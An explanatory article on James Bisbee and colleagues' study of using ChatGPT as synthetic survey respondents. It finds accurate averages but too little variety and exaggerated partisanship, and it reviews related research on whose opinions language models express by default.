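# James Bisbee on the uniformity of AI survey respondents, and whose views language models represent

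## How a language model is asked to answer a survey as someone else

Silicon sampling means having a large language model answer a survey in place of people. A large language model ("model" for short) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The researcher describes a person to the model by age, race, income, party and so on, and the model answers the questions as that person. Each simulated person is called a synthetic respondent, and a group of them is a synthetic sample, or silicon sample. In 2023 the political scientist James Bisbee and four colleagues at Vanderbilt University, Joshua Clinton, Cassy Dorff, Brenton Kenkel and Jennifer Larson, had ChatGPT answer questions from a national political survey as thousands of its real respondents. ChatGPT's average answers were close to the human averages, but its answers varied less than those of the real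 respondents and followed party more closely.

Bisbee studies how information, such as local unemployment and cues from political elites, influences public opinion and behavior. Vanderbilt University's page *James Bisbee* lists him as an assistant professor of political science and a faculty affiliate of the Data Science Institute. According to his CV, he received his doctorate from New York University in 2019 and joined Vanderbilt in 2022, after postdoctoral posts at Princeton and NYU.

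Polls have become more expensive and fewer people agree to answer them, which explains much of the interest in using language models instead. A survey can take months and thousands of dollars, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, while a model returns data in the same form within minutes for the price of a few queries. Researchers use these synthetic samples to estimate the distribution of opinions, study groups that are hard to recruit and test questionnaires before fielding them, according to Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, names Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among the companies that sell synthetic personas.

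### From a real respondent to a synthetic one

Researchers usually start with a real person. Bisbee's team used respondents from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, so that they could compare the model's answers with the human ones. They copied each respondent's age, marital status, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics.

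Those traits go into a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should play. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) print their template in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*. It gives the year and then addresses the model as "you". For example, the model might be told that the year is 2016 and that it is a 47-year-old married white woman with some college education and an income of $50,000, a moderate and a registered Republican who sometimes follows politics.

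When the team first simply asked ChatGPT to imagine being someone, it often refused or replied in loose prose that was hard to turn into data. It refused less often once the team asked it to answer from the person's perspective and added, "Use only knowledge about politics that they would have." The team then asked for a table with one row per question. In a later version, they also asked for an explanation and a confidence score for each answer, partly because a reviewer suspected that asking only for numbers hurt the model's performance.

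The questions were feeling thermometers, which pollsters have used since the 1960s. Respondents rate how warmly they feel toward a group on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 meaning neither. The prompt listed 16 targets, including the two parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, Christians, immigrants and women. The format suits a study of uniformity well because, with 101 possible answers, a researcher can see both how far apart two groups of respondents are and how much the members of one group differ among themselves. A yes-or-no question largely hides the differences within a group.

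The researcher then repeats the prompt, which can produce different answers because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and the software draws one of them. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the software picks a word that has probability *p* with a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to a thermometer score of 60 and 20% to a score of 50. At a temperature of 1, the draws follow those probabilities. The score of 60 comes up about 88% of the time at 0.7, about 99.9% of the time at 0.2, and always at 0.

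A low temperature can therefore make respondents uniform, whatever the model has learned about the variety of human opinion. In their first runs, Bisbee and colleagues tried four temperatures between 0.1 and 1. They constructed 1,440 profiles from every combination of a few ages, races, incomes and other traits, and requested 20 answers per profile at each temperature. They later used a more detailed prompt based on real ANES respondents and aimed for 30 answers per person. Averaging repeated answers gives a steadier result but removes the chance variation between them, so an analyst who wants to know how much synthetic respondents vary has to look at single answers.

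The last step is to compare the synthetic answers with the human ones. A synthetic sample may match the human average but not the spread. It may match both on every question and still, as Kumagae and Kaneko point out, consist of respondents whose combinations of answers are found in no real person. The many small choices in the setup also affect the result. Cummins generated 252 configurations of a silicon sample for a single case study, and reports that the correlation between human and synthetic patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A good or bad result therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, temperature and questions.

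### The optimistic case: *Out of One, Many*

Bisbee's team was responding to an earlier and much more hopeful paper, *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023). It proposed the term "silicon sampling" and tested the method on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so Argyle's team wrote each persona as the start of a first-person statement ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had the model complete it.

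Argyle and colleagues' central concept is algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real human groups. They argued that a model has many biases, for and against many groups, rather than the single bias critics usually describe, and that a suitable backstory can elicit the bias of a given kind of person. They set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from human text, and should be able to infer the persona from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the backstory, and the patterns linking background, belief and behavior should match those in human data.

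For the first study, they gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of 2,107 people from an earlier survey and had it list four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. They then hired 2,873 people to judge the human and synthetic lists without knowing which was which. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's party correctly well above the one-in-three chance rate for both kinds of list, though about seven percentage points more often for the human lists.

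In the second study, on voting, the team used backstories from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 ANES and measured the probability that GPT-3 would complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" with the Republican or the Democratic candidate. Because they read the probabilities directly, the temperature setting did not affect the results. GPT-3's estimate of Mitt Romney's support in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% among the ANES respondents. For Donald Trump, the figures were 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended.

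To compare votes person by person, they counted any probability above one half as a Republican vote. The resulting votes closely matched what respondents had reported in most groups, but matched poorly in one.

| Respondents | Same vote, 2012 | Same vote, 2016 | Same vote, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
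| Pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Argyle and colleagues treat the independents as the one exception and excuse it because political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. GPT-3's success may also reflect how much the backstory revealed. The backstory included party and ideology, and in American elections party nearly settles the vote. GPT-3 did best where the description made the answer nearly certain, and in 2020 it did little better than chance where party did not indicate a likely vote. When the team removed both party and ideology, the remaining traits together still predicted votes better than any single one of them, so the backstory contributed more than party alone. But the test split predictions at one half, which turned a 51% leaning and a 99% leaning into the same vote. It therefore could not have detected missing variety among people who share a description.

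The third study addressed that problem more directly. The team gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven ANES questions in the form of an interview and asked it for the twelfth, rotating which answer was missing. They measured the link between each pair of items with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). On average, GPT-3's links differed from the human ones by only 0.026 and were slightly weaker, which doesn't suggest exaggerated stereotypes. The link between party and vote, for instance, was 0.48 among people and 0.37 when GPT-3 supplied the vote.

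Some figures in the appendix do point toward uniformity. When GPT-3 had to supply a respondent's race, it made 97% of the sample white, compared with 80% of the real respondents. It made 76% of them male, compared with 48%, and gave graduate degrees to 0.2%, compared with nearly 20%. Ideology and party varied about as much as in the human data, so the loss of variety was limited to the less common answers to certain questions. Lowering the temperature from 0.7, the setting in the main runs, to 0.001 made the problem worse. GPT-3 then identified every respondent as white, and the links between traits and answers came out too strong.

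Argyle and colleagues recommended using silicon samples to pilot questions and generate hypotheses before a study of real people. Their first study cost only $29, which makes this use appealing. They never claimed that each synthetic respondent would match its human counterpart.

### Default opinions and imitation

Argyle and colleagues' reasoning also helps separate two questions that people often confuse when they discuss "whose opinions" a model has. The first is what answers the model gives by default, when nobody has told it to play anyone. The second is how well it imitates a kind of person named in the prompt.

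Write *V* for an answer, such as a vote, and *B* for a background. The share of a population that gives the answer is then

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*),

that is, the rate at which people of each background give the answer, times how common that background is, summed over all backgrounds. A model's training text comes largely from the internet, whose users do not mirror the voting public, so a model left to itself works with the wrong mix of backgrounds, the P(*B*) in the formula. Silicon sampling replaces that mix with a known one, such as the ANES sample. The correction does nothing for P(*V* | *B*), the model's picture of each kind of person. If the model has a crude idea of Republicans, then feeding it exactly the right number of Republicans produces the right number of crude Republicans.

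A model might lean left by default but still imitate conservatives accurately when told to. It could also give balanced answers by default but exaggerate the views of every persona it is asked to adopt. Bisbee's experiment mainly tests imitation.

### How answers can be too uniform and too extreme at once

It may seem contradictory to say that synthetic respondents vary too little and are also too extreme. The two complaints concern different parts of the variation. Variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. For any population divided into groups,

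total variance = variance between the group averages + average variance within the groups.

Below, "uniformity" means that a model's answers vary too little among people who share a description, and "stereotyping" means that its average answers for two groups are too far apart.

In an invented example, two groups of equal size, such as the supporters of two parties, rate a politician on a feeling thermometer, and a model then answers as if it were those people.

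| Invented figures | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group averages | 70 and 30 | 85 and 15 |
| Overall average | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 25 | 8 |
| Variance between groups | 20² = 400 | 35² = 1,225 |
| Average variance within groups | 25² = 625 | 8² = 64 |
| Total variance | 1,025 | 1,289 |
| Overall standard deviation | about 32 | about 36 |
| Share of variance between groups | 39% | 95% |

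The model widens the gap between the parties from 40 points to 70 and removes almost all the disagreement within each party. Someone who checked only the overall figures would miss this, because the average is exactly right and the overall spread is only a little too wide. In the colder group, a neutral rating of 50 is less than one standard deviation above the average for human members but more than four above the average for synthetic members, so almost no synthetic members break with their own side.

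Chen and colleagues used real data to calculate the measure in the last row of the table, the share of the variation in survey answers that a person's group explains. Among Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the answers of the models they tested, it explained as much as 67%. This share rises when the gap between groups widens and also when the spread within groups shrinks, so an analyst needs to measure the gap and the spread separately to tell stereotyping from uniformity.

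The overall spread hides the problem only where the groups are far apart. Suppose instead that members of both parties give some religious group an average rating of 65, in both the human and the model answers, and that the standard deviation within each party is still 25 for people and 8 for the model. With no gap between the parties' averages to make up for the lost variety, the overall standard deviation falls from 25 among people to 8 in the model.

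## What Bisbee and his colleagues found

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, matched 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 with synthetic respondents of the same description. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, for 30 separate sets of thermometer ratings for each person, about 3.6 million ratings in all. The ANES had asked about only 11 of the 16 groups in the prompt, so the comparisons cover only those. Bisbee led the ChatGPT analyses, and Kenkel led a smaller replication with Falcon-40B-Instruct, which anyone can download. All the models date from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

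The team chose conditions that should have favored ChatGPT. Earlier research had found that its answers lean toward American culture, and the ANES is one of the best-known American surveys. The prompt also stated the survey year, which fell before ChatGPT's training text ended. That text may have included published ANES results. The team could look into this only for Falcon, whose training data is partly public. A web archive that Falcon's developers drew on held 482 pages from the ANES website, but the team found no thermometer results among the pages about the 2016 and 2020 surveys.

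### Accurate averages, too little variety

For all 11 groups, ChatGPT's average rating fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the order of the groups from coldest to warmest was largely the same. That is a generous margin, though, because one standard deviation is roughly 20 points in the article's comparisons. ChatGPT could average 65 where real people averaged 50 and still fall within it.

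Bisbee and colleagues averaged ChatGPT's 30 answers for each person to estimate its typical answer, but they used only the first answer to measure spread, because averaging shrinks the chance variation. Averaging 30 independent answers divides the standard deviation of that variation by √30, or about 5.5. When the team repeated a prompt for a common combination of party and ideology, the ratings had a standard deviation of just under 7 points, which averaging would cut to about 1.3.

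Even so, the synthetic answers were on average only 40% as variable as the human ones, according to Bisbee and colleagues' supplement. If that figure compares standard deviations, as most of the team's comparisons do, the synthetic variance was about 16% of the human variance. The shortfall was largest for feelings toward racial and religious groups, which is consistent with the variance split.

The main runs used a temperature of 1, so a low temperature can't explain why the answers varied so little. Lower settings made them vary even less. At settings above 1, ChatGPT returned gibberish or tables that the team's software couldn't read.

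The synthetic data reproduced some of the human pattern. In the ANES, extreme liberals who were Republicans and extreme conservatives who were Democrats gave more varied answers than other people. Their synthetic counterparts also varied more than other synthetic respondents, with standard deviations above 10 points instead of just under 7, but the human spread was far larger throughout. ChatGPT's confidence scores did not indicate which answers were unstable. Most of the numerical scores were above 80%, and ratings with higher stated confidence tended to vary more across the 30 repetitions.

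### Too much weight on party

The overall averages also hid opposite errors for the two parties. When the team divided respondents by party and race, the synthetic averages for political groups were often 10 to 20 points away from the human ones. Synthetic Democrats were warmer toward liberals and colder toward conservatives than real Democrats were. Synthetic Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. Anyone relying on the synthetic data would conclude that Americans were more politically hostile than the ANES showed.

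Political scientists usually want to know how opinions relate to personal traits, and they estimate this with regressions. A regression coefficient is the difference in a rating that goes with a difference in one trait when the other traits stay the same. The team ran 22 regressions, one for each of the 11 groups in each of the two years, on the human and synthetic answers together:

rating = *α* + *γI* + *βx* + *λ*(*I* × *x*) + error.

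Here *x* stands for the respondent's traits, and *I* is 1 for a synthetic answer and 0 for a human one. The human coefficient for a trait is *β* and the synthetic coefficient is *β* + *λ*, so *λ* measures how far apart they are. Bisbee and colleagues found a statistically significant difference for 48% of the coefficients. In 32% of those cases the sign was reversed, which works out at about 15% of all coefficients. (One passage in the supplement gives 43% as the share that did not differ, which would mean that 57% did, but another passage agrees with the article that fewer than half differed.)

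With thousands of respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the 48% is a poor guide to the size of the errors. The errors varied by trait. The coefficients for ideology were close to the human ones, and those for party were in the right direction but generally too strong. The coefficients for education, gender, income and the other traits were much less accurate. In the synthetic data, for example, men were warmer toward conservatives than otherwise similar women, while the ANES showed the opposite.

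The narrow spread makes such errors harder to notice because it shrinks the estimated uncertainty around each coefficient. In the 2020 ANES data, voter registration had a marginally significant association with feelings toward one of the 11 groups, while in the synthetic data it had a significant association with feelings toward nine.

In the supplement, the team examines age as an example. Older Americans are, on average, warmer toward the Republican Party and colder toward the Democratic Party than younger ones, and ChatGPT reproduced and exaggerated this pattern. But older people also differ from younger ones in income, marriage and ideology, all of which are related to party support. Once the team held these traits constant, the human data showed no relationship between age and feelings toward the parties in 2016, and in 2020 older people were, if anything, warmer toward the Democrats.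 Older synthetic respondents were still colder toward the Democrats, because ChatGPT applied the overall difference between old and young even to people whose ideology and party the prompt had stated.

A separate experiment with the same generation of ChatGPT had similar results. Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023), in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, compared its answers on seven policy questions with a survey of about 60,000 Americans. On most of the questions, ChatGPT's averages for liberals, moderates and conservatives correlated above 85% with the human averages. It reproduced differences by age, race and gender much less accurately. For instance, older people in the survey felt considerably safer around the police than younger people did, but ChatGPT's answers did not show this difference. They also showed a large gap between men and women over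 a total ban on abortion, while the gap in the survey was far smaller.

To see how much each part of the description contributed, Bisbee's team reran the experiment with only the political traits and then with only the demographic ones. Leaving out the demographic traits barely changed the average error, but leaving out the political traits made the errors much larger for the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims.

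### What the errors do to a sample-size calculation

Argyle and colleagues had recommended silicon samples for planning studies of real people. One common planning task is to work out how many people to interview, and Bisbee and colleagues tested this on a study of affective polarization, the gap between how warmly partisans rate their own party and how warmly they rate the other one. In the 2012 ANES the gap averaged 47.4 points. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether it has grown since then, and wants a 99% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed is roughly

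*n* ≈ (1.96 + 2.33)² × (standard deviation / effect)²,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 2.33 from the 99% chance of detection, and the effect is the change since 2012.

| | ANES answers | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Change since 2012 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Implied gap, 2016–2020 | 55.2 | 59.9 |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| (Standard deviation / effect)² | 16.2 | 1.66 |
| People needed | about 300 | about 31 |

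The article reports a required sample of 299 people for the human data and, for ChatGPT, 33 in the text and 35 in the table. The synthetic data therefore understate the required sample almost tenfold. Their narrow spread accounts for a factor of (31.4/16.1)² ≈ 3.8 and the inflated effect for (12.5/7.8)² ≈ 2.6, which multiply to about 9.8, so uniformity contributes more to the error here than stereotyping does. If the ANES figures are right, a researcher who trusted ChatGPT and interviewed 33 people would detect the change less than a third of the time.

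The inflated effect came from a fairly small error. ChatGPT's gap between the parties was about 5 points wider than the human one, a difference of less than a tenth. But the study concerns the change since 2012, which is itself small, so an extra 5 points makes that change look 60% larger.

### The same prompt three months later

The team ran a simpler version of its prompt in April, June and July 2023. This version left out ideology, marital status, voter registration and political interest, and set the year to 2019. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo on June 25, between the second and third runs.

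The June ratings differed from the April ones by no more than chance would explain. In July the extremes had moved toward the middle. The line that best fits the two sets of ratings is

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating,

so a rating of 10 in April became about 27 in July, while a rating of 90 became about 87. Overall, 48% of the ratings were higher in July and 27% were lower, with some differences as large as 50 points. Bisbee and colleagues also compared the two runs separately for Democrats, Independents and Republicans and found almost no correlation between them. Party was nearly the only thing about a synthetic respondent that carried over from April to July.

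Nobody outside OpenAI could tell why the ratings had changed. The team suggests that further training on human feedback, which adjusts a model to give answers people rate highly, may have stopped ChatGPT from expressing the coldest feelings. New training text is another possibility. Sanders and colleagues queried a fixed version of the model several times between April and August 2023 and got highly consistent results. Researchers can therefore avoid some of the problem by choosing a version that the company doesn't update, but only as long as the company keeps it available. OpenAI promised access to the version behind Bisbee's original analysis only until September 2023, months before the article appeared.

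The change also led the team to move its original main claim to the supplement. The 2023 preprint, which Sanders and colleagues cite as *Artificially precise extremism: How internet-trained LLMs exaggerate our differences*, claimed from the April data that ChatGPT exaggerated the gap between feelings toward Democrats and Republicans by a factor of about 6.5. A comparison with a separate 2021 survey of 2,322 Americans gave similar evidence. In later runs, the exaggeration was weaker and varied with the kind of respondent and the group being rated.

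The factor of 6.5 was unreliable in any case. The team divided each synthetic gap by the matching human gap and averaged the resulting ratios. It acknowledges that human gaps close to zero inflate this average. Suppose one real person's ratings of the two parties differ by 2 points and the synthetic counterpart's by 40, while in a second pair both gaps are 60. The ratios are 20 and 1, which average 10.5, but the average gap is only 50 points for the synthetic respondents and 31 for the real people. The finding that many subgroup averages are off by 10 to 20 points remains in the article. Exaggerated polarization still appeared in almost all of the later runs, but the evidence for uniformity is more consistent.

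### Other prompts, models and questions

One reviewer suggested that the exaggeration might arise because a model told "You are a Republican" reproduces what people imagine Republicans to be like. The political scientists Levendusky and Malhotra had shown in 2016 that people believe the other side's views are more extreme than they are. The team therefore rewrote the description in the first person ("I am a ..."), which is closer to how Argyle and colleagues had written their backstories.

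Changing the pronoun reduced the exaggeration, so the reviewer may have been right about where some of the stereotyping came from. Synthetic Democrats became more accurate in three of four comparisons, and synthetic partisans no longer rated the opposing ideological camp more coldly than real partisans did. But the sample as a whole did not improve. Most of the other subgroup averages became less accurate, and the average error grew for every group except liberals and Muslims.

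GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, did not clearly improve on GPT-3.5. The team collected only one answer per person from it, and asked only about Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives. Its average error was about the same. Its answers about liberals and conservatives again varied too little. Its answers about the parties varied more than the human answers, but that could reflect a wider gap between Democrats and Republicans as much as variety within each party. GPT-4 also repeated the mistake about age.

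The team also reports that GPT-4's ratings rose by only 0.58 points for each extra point in the matching person's rating, compared with 0.63 for GPT-3.5. It treats a slope of 1 as perfect, which is too strict for a synthetic sample. Two real people with the same description often disagree, so even a flawless simulation of everyone who fits a description would have a slope below 1.

Falcon made the opposite error about polarization. Its synthetic partisans were nearly always cooler toward their own party and warmer toward the other one than real partisans. In the sample-size example, Falcon's answers implied that polarization had fallen by 17.5 points since 2012, and that 26 people would be enough to detect the change. The standard deviation of its ratings was just under 60% of the human figure. Falcon often returned unusable text, so the team requested ten answers for each rating and averaged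 the valid ones. The averaging explains some of the narrow spread, unless the team measured the spread from single answers, as they had with ChatGPT. Of Falcon's regression coefficients, 49% differed significantly from the human ones, and 36% of those had the wrong sign. Stereotyping therefore depended on the model, so a researcher could not correct for it by assuming that models always exaggerate.

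Thermometers may be an unusually hard format for a language model, so Bisbee and colleagues also tried questions with a few labeled answers, taken from the 2016 International Social Survey Programme. One was about whether the government should finance projects to create jobs, and the team counted neutral answers as in favor. ChatGPT matched the answers of 92% of the people in favor but only 5% of those against. So it answered "in favor" for nearly everyone, and slightly more often for opponents than for supporters.

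This result sounds worse than it is. Most real respondents also supported the projects, and a synthetic sample with exactly the right share of supporters would still misclassify most of the opponents if nothing in their descriptions set them apart. The prompt gave only age, marital status, gender, education and country, and left out politics. Two other results from the same test are harder to excuse. ChatGPT placed its American respondents either for or against cuts in government spending, and its answers had no visible relationship to what their human counterparts thought. It also gave practically the same answer for every description when asked whether to allow protests and revolutionary meetings or books. The team repeated the exercise for 35 countries and found that accuracy depended much more on the question than on the country.

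### The objection to replacing respondents

Bisbee and colleagues also object to replacing surveys with language models on ethical grounds that better accuracy would not remove. Public opinion research began as a way of asking people what they think, and surveys often serve as a check on those in power. A prediction from a model whose assumptions and training text are unknown does neither. Surveys also track how opinions change, whereas a model extrapolates from what people have already written. They warn that using a model in place of a survey "risks hard-wiring the past into the present."

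Their own data contain a mild example. Between 2016 and 2020, real respondents' feelings shifted in different directions depending on their party and the group they were rating, while almost all the synthetic ratings stayed the same or became warmer. Sanders and colleagues found a much clearer example. They asked ChatGPT, whose training text ended in September 2021, about American involvement in response to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It predicted that very liberal Americans would oppose involvement, as many on the left had opposed the invasion of Iraq, but in the human survey, support was nearly uniform across the political spectrum.

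Bisbee and his colleagues write that training a model on survey data might improve both the spread of its answers and how well they reflect the relationships between traits and opinions. They leave open whether a prompt that works for one set of questions will work for another, and whether researchers should have to register their prompts in advance and archive old models. They also concede that the ANES could be wrong and ChatGPT closer to the truth, since many people refuse to take surveys, but they see no way to test this without a better survey than the ANES, which costs $14 million. Researchers who used synthetic respondents instead of running a survey would also have no human answers to check them against. The team suggests counting missing and nonsensical answers, but doubts that either check would be enough.

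## Whose opinions language models express

Bisbee's team assigned ChatGPT personas, whereas *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied the opinions models express by default. The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models and compared their answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Hindus, widowed people and people with incomes below $30,000.

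The questions come from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns and privacy to family life and automation. Santurkar's team named the collection OpinionQA. Four of the models, including OpenAI's davinci, were base models, which had only learned to predict internet text. OpenAI and AI21 Labs had trained the other five further on human demonstrations or ratings. The most recent was OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

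### From answer probabilities to a similarity score

The prompt gives a question and labels the options A, B, C and so on. The researchers read the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text, leave out the refusal option, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. If A, B and C have probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%, the model's opinion distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%. One query yields a whole distribution, whereas Bisbee's team had to collect many written answers.

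Most Pew options form a scale, so an answer one step away from the human one should count as a smaller error than an answer three steps away. The team used the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, if moving all the answers by one step costs 1. With *N* options, the similarity on one question is

similarity = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

and the overall score is the average over all questions. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions. An invented question with four options shows how it behaves.

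| Invented answers | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Model that always gives the commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Model that always gives the rarest answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Model that picks at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.83 |

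To match the people, the first model would have to move 30% of its answers by one step, 20% by two and 10% by three, an average of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1 step per answer. Picking answers at random scores higher than always giving the most popular answer because spreading answers across the options raises the score. A model can therefore score fairly high without any knowledge of what people think.

### Which groups the models matched

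Each of the 60 groups resembled the whole public more closely than any model did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

| Similarity to | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
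| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduates | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |

Davinci came closest to people with low incomes or little schooling and scored lowest, at 0.752, for Orthodox Christians. For text-davinci-003, liberals were the best match and very conservative people the worst, but the lean varied by topic, and on religion the model was closer to conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the workers OpenAI had reported hiring to rate answers, who were mostly young and college-educated, but they do not claim to have shown that these workers caused the shift.

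The paper's abstract lists older and widowed people as poorly represented, but those gaps are almost absent in text-davinci-003. The model scored 0.694 for widowed people and 0.698 for married people, and its scores for the oldest and youngest groups differed by only 0.002.

### Narrower answers after further training

Text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table worse than davinci did, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. When the researchers replaced each group's answers with its most common answer, text-davinci-003 came close to liberals and moderates. Its answers resembled the typical liberal opinion but left out the disagreement among liberals. Bisbee's team found the same uniformity in ChatGPT's personas.

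OpenAI had built text-davinci-003 from a later model than davinci, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on human feedback. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several models with their own tuned versions, using a different measure on which 0 means identical distributions. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Americans' answers to a set of international survey questions rose from 0.36 to 0.52 after tuning, and for the smaller of two Llama 2 models it rose from 0.43 to 0.56. The only exception to this increase was GPT-3 on a personality test. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model's first training encourages it to give each answer about as often as people write it, while the later training does not.

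### Asking a model to speak for a group

Santurkar's team also tried persona prompts for 22 groups, on 500 questions where those groups often disagree. The prompts gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, the team counted only the version that came closest to the group's real answers. This makes the models look better than they would in practice, since a researcher without human data could not know which version to choose.

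Even so, most models improved only modestly, and by similar amounts for every group, so most of the gaps between groups remained. With these prompts, text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 for liberals and 0.748 for conservatives. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, was nearly even, at 0.817 for Democrats and 0.812 for Republicans. Davinci, which had no further training, scored higher than both models for each party, as one would expect from a score that rewards spread.

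### The objection from option order

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that such scores reveal more about the survey than about the model. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly survey of US households, and varied the order of the answer options. Every model favored whichever option was labeled A, and the smaller ones chose it most of the time. When they relabeled option B as "I", the small models switched to "I", perhaps because English sentences often begin with that word.

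The standard correction is to ask each question with its answer options in every possible order and average the results. Once the team did this, base models gave all options nearly equal probability, whatever the question. Real answers vary by question. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to random picking on only 6 of the 25 questions.

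A model that picks at random looks most similar to whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. In the invented example it scored 0.83. Against a second group that answered 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, it would score 0.63, though its answers are unrelated to either group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and again when they reran the Pew questions with Santurkar's score. People with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whom Santurkar's base models had matched best, had the most evenly spread answers in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), a later study of labeling tasks, found a similar pattern. How much people disagreed about an item was a far better predictor of whether a model agreed with them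 than their race, gender or education.

Santurkar's conclusions about base models and about neglected groups therefore lose most of their support. The lean toward Democrats in OpenAI's tuned models holds up better. Santurkar's team had repeated its analysis with each question's options in one random order. The leans below are the Democratic score minus the Republican score.

| Lean toward Democrats | Original order | Shuffled order |
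|---|---|---|
| davinci (base model) | +0.012 | −0.003 |
| AI21 Labs' tuned model | +0.019 | −0.011 |
| text-davinci-002 | +0.020 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-003 | +0.039 | +0.047 |

Testing one random order of the answer options per question is a weaker check than testing every order, but over nearly 1,500 questions a preference for the letter A should largely cancel out. Under this check, the small leans of davinci and the AI21 model disappeared, while those of OpenAI's tuned models grew. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberals could also be an artifact, but they did not run OpenAI's models on the Pew questions because of the cost.

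The objection hardly applies to Bisbee's main experiment, which asked for numbers from 0 to 100 and had no lettered options. Random numbers in that range would average 50 for every group, with a standard deviation of about 29. ChatGPT ranked the groups as people did, and its ratings varied far too little to be random. However, option order might help explain Bisbee's smaller test with labeled answers, in which ChatGPT answered "in favor" for nearly everyone.

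Dominguez-Olmedo's team also had models fill in whole questionnaires from scratch, adding each answer to the prompt before the next question. A simple classifier could tell the results from real census responses more than 90% of the time, and from real ANES responses more than 99% of the time. The models' task was harder than the one Bisbee set, because they had to invent the people as well as their opinions.

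### Default opinions of newer models

The Democratic lean has lasted. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) measured how closely the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on OpinionQA matched each party's. It scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans, close to text-davinci-003's 0.718 and 0.679. They also found that a little extra training can shift the lean. Training on 200 right-leaning answers about economics shrank the gap from 0.047 to 0.008. Training on 100 answers about music, written in the voice of a conservative country music fan, left the model closer to Republicans than to Democrats by 0.058.

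*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. By Santurkar's distance measure, each model was closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of 1,540 Pew questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones. The models' answers still varied little, and were usually the same letter when the researchers repeated a question at a temperature of 1.

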